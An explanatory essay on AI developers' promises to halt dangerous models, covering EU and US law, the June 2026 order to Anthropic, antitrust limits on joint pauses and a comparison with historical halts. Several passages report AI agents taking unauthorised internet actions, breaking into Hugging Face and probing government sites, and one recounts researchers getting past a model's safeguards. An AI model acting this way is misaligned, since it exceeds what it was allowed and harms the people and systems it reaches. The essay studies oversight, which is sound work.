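The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, whether or not they have promised to do so. If an evaluation by the European Commission raises serious and substantiated concern about such a risk, Article 93 allows it to require the provider to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first open a dialogue with the provider and accept binding commitments from it. A provider that refuses to comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

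The Commission acts through its AI Office, and its power to fine these providers began in August 2026. That power mainly covers sales, because the Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A developer that trained a dangerous model in California and used it only internally might never fall under the Commission's authority.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply, fills part of this gap. Its signatories promise to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must reduce the risks before going on, and withhold or withdraw the model if necessary. xAI's phrase "will only proceed", from June 2026, closely follows this wording. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta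 refused to sign.

Each signatory defines its own levels of acceptable risk and may revise them, but it must explain the changes and send the AI Office the new framework within five business days. Breaking the code is not in itself an offence, but doing so makes it harder for a company to show that it has met its duties under the Act. Those duties remain even if the company rewrites its framework.

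| Law | Can it force a halt? | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | May a developer weaken its framework first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if the developer's framework requires one | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Yes, publishing a justification within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California, apart from the filing requirement | State attorney general; Department of Financial Services for filings | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Yes, on the same terms |
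| EU AI Act | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing a model on the market | European Commission | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, but the duty to reduce systemic risk remains |

### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was released to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

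The letter imposed a licence requirement, though news reports generally described it as an order to suspend the models. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes Lutnick as requiring Anthropic to apply for a licence before any transfer "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under its terms, American citizens could keep using the models, as could lawful residents, whom the legal definition of a foreign person excludes. Anthropic cut off everyone because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

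The department's letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the department inform a company privately that it needs a licence, where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Before the letter was public, commentators had to guess at its legal basis, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) pointed to a different power, over exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

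Lutnick did not explain why these models posed such a risk. According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic called the finding minor and reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration's version was that Amazon had raised a concern and Anthropic had not responded to it seriously.

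Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, gave a House committee a third account in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body. Anthropic, which had an interest in the matter, wrote that researchers from the same centre had tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published an assessment that would reconcile Kessler's account with Anthropic's.

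On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of organisations and to its own foreign staff. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, ending a licence requirement that had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic confirmed in a notice on 30 June that the controls on both models had been lifted, although S&P Global called this a partial reversal.

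Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but refused harmless programming requests more often. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on procedures for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

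The order's legal basis was weak in at least two places. The military intelligence provision concerns particular countries, yet Lutnick applied it to every foreigner. The department also had to treat using a model as exporting it, although a customer in Canada who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had concluded that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the department may reply by citing the risk of *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a vast number of questions and trains another model on the answers. But under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program is not an export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes recover the source code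 from it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Congress was meanwhile considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote use, which suggests that some members thought it lacked that power.

The order held back a release but did not halt training, although the ban on access by foreign employees could have disrupted research if it had lasted. It was an impressive test of government authority, because Anthropic disagreed with the order and obeyed it the same evening. It was much less useful as a model for deciding when to stop. The fracking regulator in Lancashire had a published limit that anyone could compare with a public list of earthquakes, whereas Lutnick had no published trigger, gave no standard of evidence and set no condition for restarting. He could act quickly on a suspicion, which is useful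 if the danger is real, but no developer could have known beforehand what would cause a halt.

Anthropic objected on these grounds. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic added that if a narrow way around a model's safeguards were enough to justify recalling it, no developer could release anything. That is probably right, since nobody knows how to make a model completely resistant to such workarounds.

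### Proposals for a regular process

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that let developers voluntarily show the government new frontier models up to 30 days before release. The arrangement soon looked less voluntary. In late June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Jeffrey Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of general rules.

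The second part of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in November 2026, proposed such rules. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block training it considered too risky. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training went considerably further than Anthropic's request in June, which was only for a lawful way to block releases. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

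OpenAI has put more weight on standards common to all developers. Its September guidelines recommend safety cases, but do not call for a law that would require them and let a regulator reject them. Under such a law, training would need approval in roughly the way a new drug does.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a common scale for judging how serious it is when someone gets round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's proposal scores four things: how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first. A scale like this would have given Lutnick and Anthropic definite criteria to argue over in June. But for the worst cases, Anthropic promises only to start adding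 protections immediately, and it does not name a score at which it would withdraw the model.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would forbid developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, so unlike penalties under the state laws, it would grow the longer a developer delayed. Developers would have to submit to the tests but not pass them, though the government would use the results to recommend permanent rules. The White House wants Congress to override state laws. If Congress did that without replacing them, developers could again break their own frameworks without being fined.

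### Capture, China and the abuse of power

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. The worry is reasonable, because a company worth more than a trillion dollars can easily pay for evaluators and a three-month wait, while a smaller rival trying to catch up may run out of money. Large firms would also supply much of the expertise on which a regulator depends. Limiting the rules to the most capable models spares most start-ups, but not one that is about to overtake the leaders. Still, a rule can benefit Anthropic and also make AI safer, as restrictions on CFCs benefited DuPont and protected the ozone layer. The objection is therefore a better argument for keeping the companies from writing the tests than for having no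 tests.

The other common objection is that American rules would hand the lead to China. A law removes one excuse for continuing, because a developer's American rivals face the same rule, but it doesn't stop Chinese developers. The June episode gives this objection some support. If Anthropic's tests were right, anyone who wanted to do what the Amazon researchers had done could have used Kimi K2.7 throughout the 18 days, so the order deprived American customers of a product without taking the ability away from anybody. Some European lawmakers also described Washington's power as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

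But this argument is strongest where several countries already have the dangerous ability. When a single American company is well ahead, as Anthropic believed it was in hacking when it withheld Mythos Preview, a halt keeps the ability from others for as long as the lead lasts. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up some of that lead, and possibly all of it, depending on how far behind the Chinese developers are, which outsiders can only estimate.

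A government could also misuse the power. Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Nobody has shown that this happened with the June order, but the public cannot rule it out because the order was a secret letter with no stated reason. A government could do more harm to a company it disfavours by blocking its training than by delaying its sales.

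### Why developers can't simply agree to stop

Developers who would each stop if the others did could agree to stop together, but in the United States such an agreement could be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and its main targets include agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A joint decision to delay better models would restrict output in much the same way as a joint decision to make less steel. Customers who win such a case can recover three times their losses.

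A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on price competition among its engineers, which the society defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to weigh the safety argument and left it to Congress to decide whether competition in some field was too dangerous. A narrower agreement, such as one to share test methods, is much more likely to survive a legal challenge because it need not limit anybody's output.

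A company may lawfully stop alone, and several may stop at about the same time if each decides independently. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that would restrict them all. But a public promise to pause if a named rival does the same comes close to an offer. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, with using remarks to stock analysts to invite its only competitor to collude. This kind of conditional pledge therefore carries the most legal risk, though it also makes the most strategic sense for an AI developer.

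Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI's name after it joined SpaceX) on 18 September 2026. Amodei had called that month for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all backed the call. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers alleged that this public support amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors. Their case is clearly difficult, because calling for government action is normally protected and similar speeches do not prove a deal. But the companies' later pauses could give the subscribers more evidence to cite, even if each company acted alone.

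Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, because developers can already exchange much of what they know about testing but would take a serious antitrust risk if they agreed on a date to stop training. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption for safety talks could also shelter talks about prices or products. Guidance is easier to withdraw if companies abuse it, but it does not bind the courts or stop customers from suing. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every developer would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree on one themselves.

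## What separates the promises that led to a halt from those that did not

American antitrust law makes it risky for AI developers to agree on a halt, so each must decide alone whether to keep its promise, as DuPont and Philip Morris did. The table below compares the main cases. It includes some halts that no earlier pledge required and two that governments imposed, because they show what happens when no condition for stopping was set in advance or when someone else decides. In one case, which became public around 1 September 2026, Anthropic temporarily stopped some reinforcement learning after its AI agents, working in test environments, took unauthorised actions on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

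| Case | Trigger | Burden of proof | Decider | Cost of stopping | From evidence to halt | Length of halt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, CFCs | "Reputable evidence" of a health hazard | Others must show danger | DuPont | A business worth about 2% of sales | About 12 years to the decision, 19 to the end of general US production | Permanent | Kept late |
| Philip Morris, cigarettes | Any thought that the product is harmful | Suspicion on paper; proof of danger in practice | Philip Morris | Its main business | No halt | None | Broken |
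| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Hazards not yet evaluated or contained | Precautions before resuming | The scientists | Delay; possible loss of credit | 3 months from the committee's meeting | About 7 months for most work | Honoured |
| Bird flu, 2012 | None stated | Unstated | The scientists; US officials for US work | A year of a main line of research | Months after the experiments | 1 year, longer in the US | Honoured, but criticism may have been the cause |
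| Embryo editing, 2015 | Unresolved safety or no broad consensus | Safety must be shown | Unstated | The chance to be first | No halt by He Jiankui | None | Defied by a scientist who had not promised |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | No compelling evidence of safety | Safety must be shown | Unstated | A long-term research goal | Before anyone could make them | Open-ended | Honoured so far, with little temptation |
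| Hormone trial, 2002 | Breast cancer past a preset limit, plus net harm | Harm, to a preset degree | Board advises, sponsor decides | The rest of the trial; no sales | Soon after results crossed the limit | Permanent | Honoured at little cost |
| Torcetrapib, 2006 | Excess deaths with *p* below 0.01 | Harm, to a preset degree | Board advises, Pfizer decides | Nearly $1 billion, mostly lost anyway | Under a day | Permanent | Honoured |
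| Vioxx, 2004 | None for a drug on sale | Others must show danger | Merck | $2.5 billion a year | 4 years from the first warning, about a week from the board's advice | Permanent | No pledge covered sales |
| Lancashire fracking, 2018–19 | Tremor above magnitude 0.5 | A tremor is enough | The regulator | Interrupted work, then the site | At once | 18 hours to permanent | Obeyed, but imposed by government |
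| Anthropic, 2023 promise | Safeguards lag behind the model | Safety must be shown | Anthropic | Falling behind rivals | No halt under the promise | None | Rewritten before it was tested |
| Anthropic, some reinforcement learning, 2026 | None written | Unstated | Anthropic | Lost training time | After the incidents | Temporary | No pledge required it |
| Anthropic, pretraining, November 2026 | None cited | Unstated | Anthropic | Delay; over 100 staff moved | No incident prompted it | At least 6 weeks | No pledge cited |
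| OpenAI, work on Astra, August 2026 | Critical hacking ability | Failure to rule out danger is enough | OpenAI | Delayed research | Within a day | Weeks; release came after 27 days | Honoured in part |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | None written | OpenAI must be confident of safety | OpenAI | Lost training time | Up to 5 days | 6 to 11 days | No pledge required it |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | An unpublished "bar" | Safety must be shown | OpenAI | The October launch | Before release | Permanent for that version | Not clearly tied to a pledge |
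| Meta, 2025 rule | Critical risk | Danger must be shown | Meta | Untested | No halt | None | Rewritten before it was tested |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Risks the company finds unacceptable | Varies | The company | Untested | No known halt | None | Never triggered, on public evidence |
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | None published | Unstated | Commerce secretary | Sales of two models | Same evening as the order | Up to 18 days | Not a pledge |

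These are the well-documented cases, so they don't show how often such promises succeed. Lawsuits exposed the cigarette makers' private papers, but a company that quietly forgot a promise may have left no record. Five of the rows describe halts at two rival AI companies within about four months, and each company knew what the other was doing. The features that might explain a halt also tend to occur together. The torcetrapib trial, for example, had a numerical limit, an outside committee and a strict regulator, so it can't show on its own which of them mattered.

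### Five explanations

A measurable trigger seems to shorten the delay before a halt, because people can argue for years about what counts as reputable evidence but not about whether a seismometer read more than 0.5. Pfizer stopped its trials within a day of learning that deaths had passed the limit, while DuPont needed about twelve years to accept that the evidence met its condition. The recombinant DNA scientists are the clearest exception. Their letter gave two different conditions for resuming, both vague, yet no breach ever came to light. A company can also drop a numerical limit as easily as a vague one, as xAI did with its limit on dishonesty, even though its latest tested model was well within it.

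In the drug trials and at the Lancashire wells, outsiders found the problem, even where the company kept the final decision. OpenAI is an exception, because it ran the tests on Astra, judged the results and chose the remedy itself, yet still paused some of the work within a day. Outside review also did not always lead to a halt. An outside board noticed an excess of heart trouble among patients in Merck's Vioxx trial and let the trial continue.

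Independence may matter more for the decision to restart, because a company that wants to get back to work is poorly placed to judge whether it has fixed everything. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements of its own. In September one of its research models gained unauthorised internet access, and the company halted training again until 1 October. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, KSL reported.

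A third explanation is that companies stop when stopping would cost less than carrying on, and new evidence can quickly change which costs more. CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, while Philip Morris would have lost its main business. Merck had made no promise, but it gave up $2.5 billion a year by withdrawing Vioxx within about a week of its board's advice. Continuing would have been expensive too, because a placebo trial had just linked the drug to heart attacks and injured patients could sue.

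Outside pressure was building before several of the halts. DuPont faced bills in Congress, and the flu researchers faced public criticism. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Lieu's office. TechSpot noted that OpenAI announced its 18 August slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that did not slow down. The threat probably came after OpenAI had paused work on Astra, in which case it cannot explain that first pause.

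Federal pressure was also mixed. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump said, in the week of OpenAI's September halt, that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". Philip Morris is the hardest case for this explanation, because it faced decades of pressure from doctors, officials and lawyers and fought back. But Congress never banned cigarettes, and pressure brings a halt only when whoever made the promise expects continuing to be worse than stopping.

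Most of the AI companies' own halts were short, and a short halt need not disturb the next product. In August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company still expected to release new models soon and that its two-week pause would affect later ones (quoted in Liu, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). Pfizer, by contrast, took less than a day to give up torcetrapib permanently. Short halts are also harder to interpret. Liu relayed the suspicion that developers might announce a safety pause to explain a training run that was going badly, which outsiders could hardly distinguish from a real one.

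### Why a promise weakens when it falls due

None of the five explains every case, partly because one can make up for the lack of another. The economic theory of *time-inconsistent* plans helps to show how. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one when it is made but not when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this can happen even to a planner who understands the situation perfectly and never changes aims.

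One of their examples concerns a government that does not want people to build houses on a flood plain and announces that it will not protect any built there. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will do better to build dams than to let them flood, so they build, and the government builds the dams. The announcement was meant to influence the builders, who have already decided by the time the government has to act on it. The government makes the best choice open to it at each point, so it is not being short-sighted. It needed a law against building on the flood plain, which would have taken the later choice away.

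A promise to stop can fail in the same way. Suppose two AI companies find that their models are dangerous, and the rival is willing to stop first if it trusts the other company to follow. These invented figures give the company's profit in billions of dollars:

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | 8 | 2 |
| Company continues | 10 | 5 |

The company earns 8 if both stop and 5 if both continue, so its best plan is to promise to stop and persuade the rival to go first. Once the rival has stopped, however, the company can earn 10 by continuing. A rival that foresees this will not stop, and then the company should not stop either, because it would earn 2 by stopping alone and 5 by continuing. It ends up with 5 instead of 8 because it had no way to bind itself to its promise.

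Now suppose that the company would lose *B* billion dollars if outsiders could show that it had broken its promise, and that they have a chance *q* of being able to show it. If it cares only about money, it will keep the promise when

*q* × *B* > the gain from continuing

The gain is 2 if the rival stops (10 − 8) and 3 if the rival continues (5 − 2). If *B* is 4, the company will stop alongside its rival when *q* is above one half, but will stop alone only when *q* is above three quarters.

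All five explanations affect this comparison. A measurable trigger and an independent decider raise *q*, and outside pressure raises *B*. A good substitute or a short halt reduces the gain from continuing. Pfizer had nothing to gain by continuing to test a drug that seemed to be killing patients, so it hardly needed a promise. The biologists of 1974 faced a high *q*, because anyone who ran a forbidden experiment would have had to publish it to get credit. Philip Morris had much to gain from selling cigarettes and faced a very low *q*, because its promise depended on what it privately thought.

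A company may also do better by changing a promise early. If the embarrassment of a rewrite lowers the company's payoff by 1 and it expects its rival to continue, its payoff is 4 from rewriting and carrying on, compared with 2 from stopping alone. Anthropic's removal of its pause clause is consistent with this, but a company may also rewrite a promise because it has learned something new, which is not time inconsistency. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule may prescribe different responses to different events, provided that it fixes them in advance. A promise can therefore be binding if it includes an escape clause from the start, but not if the company is free to add one later.

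The real payoffs may favour stopping more than those in the table. If the danger of carrying on alone lowered the payoff for doing so from 10 to less than 8, the company would want to stop whenever its rival did, as in Carlsmith's example of two countries. But he cautions that some developers may not believe in the danger and would then carry on whatever the others did.

### The chemical industry's voluntary code

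Economists have used data to test one large set of voluntary promises, made under a programme called Responsible Care. American chemical makers set it up in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to keep improving their environmental and safety performance, but each chose its own targets and assessed its own progress, as AI developers do under their frameworks. By 2000 the chemical makers' trade association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members did not promise to stop production, so the programme is only indirect evidence about halts.

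King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tracked 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the EPA. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between firms. They were therefore cautious about concluding that membership made companies worse, but more confident that it had not made them better. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report great progress while improving more slowly than its competitors.

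Firms that choose to join a programme may differ from those that don't in ways the data do not capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by studying firms that own several plants. Regulatory pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead a firm to join, but it should not directly change how much the firm's plant in Louisiana pollutes. If pollution in Louisiana still differs, membership is a likely reason. They found no average reduction in pollution from membership across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution, adjusted for the number of employees, rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another, which may not always be true.

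The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. One possible explanation for the contrast with pollution is that companies had more reason of their own to keep the promise about accidents, which wreck their own plants, whereas emissions mostly harm other people.

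King and Lenox suspected that such programmes need penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. They pointed to the American nuclear industry, whose own safety institute had twice sent its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they suggest that outside inspection achieves little unless a bad report has serious consequences.

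### Whether a vague promise is better than none

Outsiders can hold a company to even a loosely worded promise by quoting it, which makes a breach more likely to be obvious. Three senators quoted DuPont's pledge in 1988, and the company confirmed it in writing shortly before the decisive evidence arrived. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's halt to reinforcement learning with the company's earlier assurance that it would not need one if its guardrails were followed.

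Responsible Care's critics had some success of this kind. The programme's vice-president told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that it had taken King and Lenox's criticism seriously. It had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a security programme that outsiders would verify. Later studies of certification suggest that the critics won better procedures but little measurable improvement in emissions or accidents.

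A vague promise can also do harm by reassuring people too soon. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to other companies after the industry began to regulate itself. The programme apparently protected its members' standing, although the pollution studies suggest it did not make them cleaner. Philip Morris benefited similarly from its promise by presenting the continued sale of cigarettes as a sign that they were safe.

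The value of a vague promise therefore depends on who can press the company to keep it. The senators could threaten DuPont with legislation and cite published science. Smokers in 1954 had no such power and could not see what Philip Morris's scientists knew. Outside evaluators now work in some AI developers' offices, and California's attorney general can sue developers for breaking their own frameworks. But the researchers who graded those frameworks found few measurable conditions, so officials may struggle to identify a clear violation.
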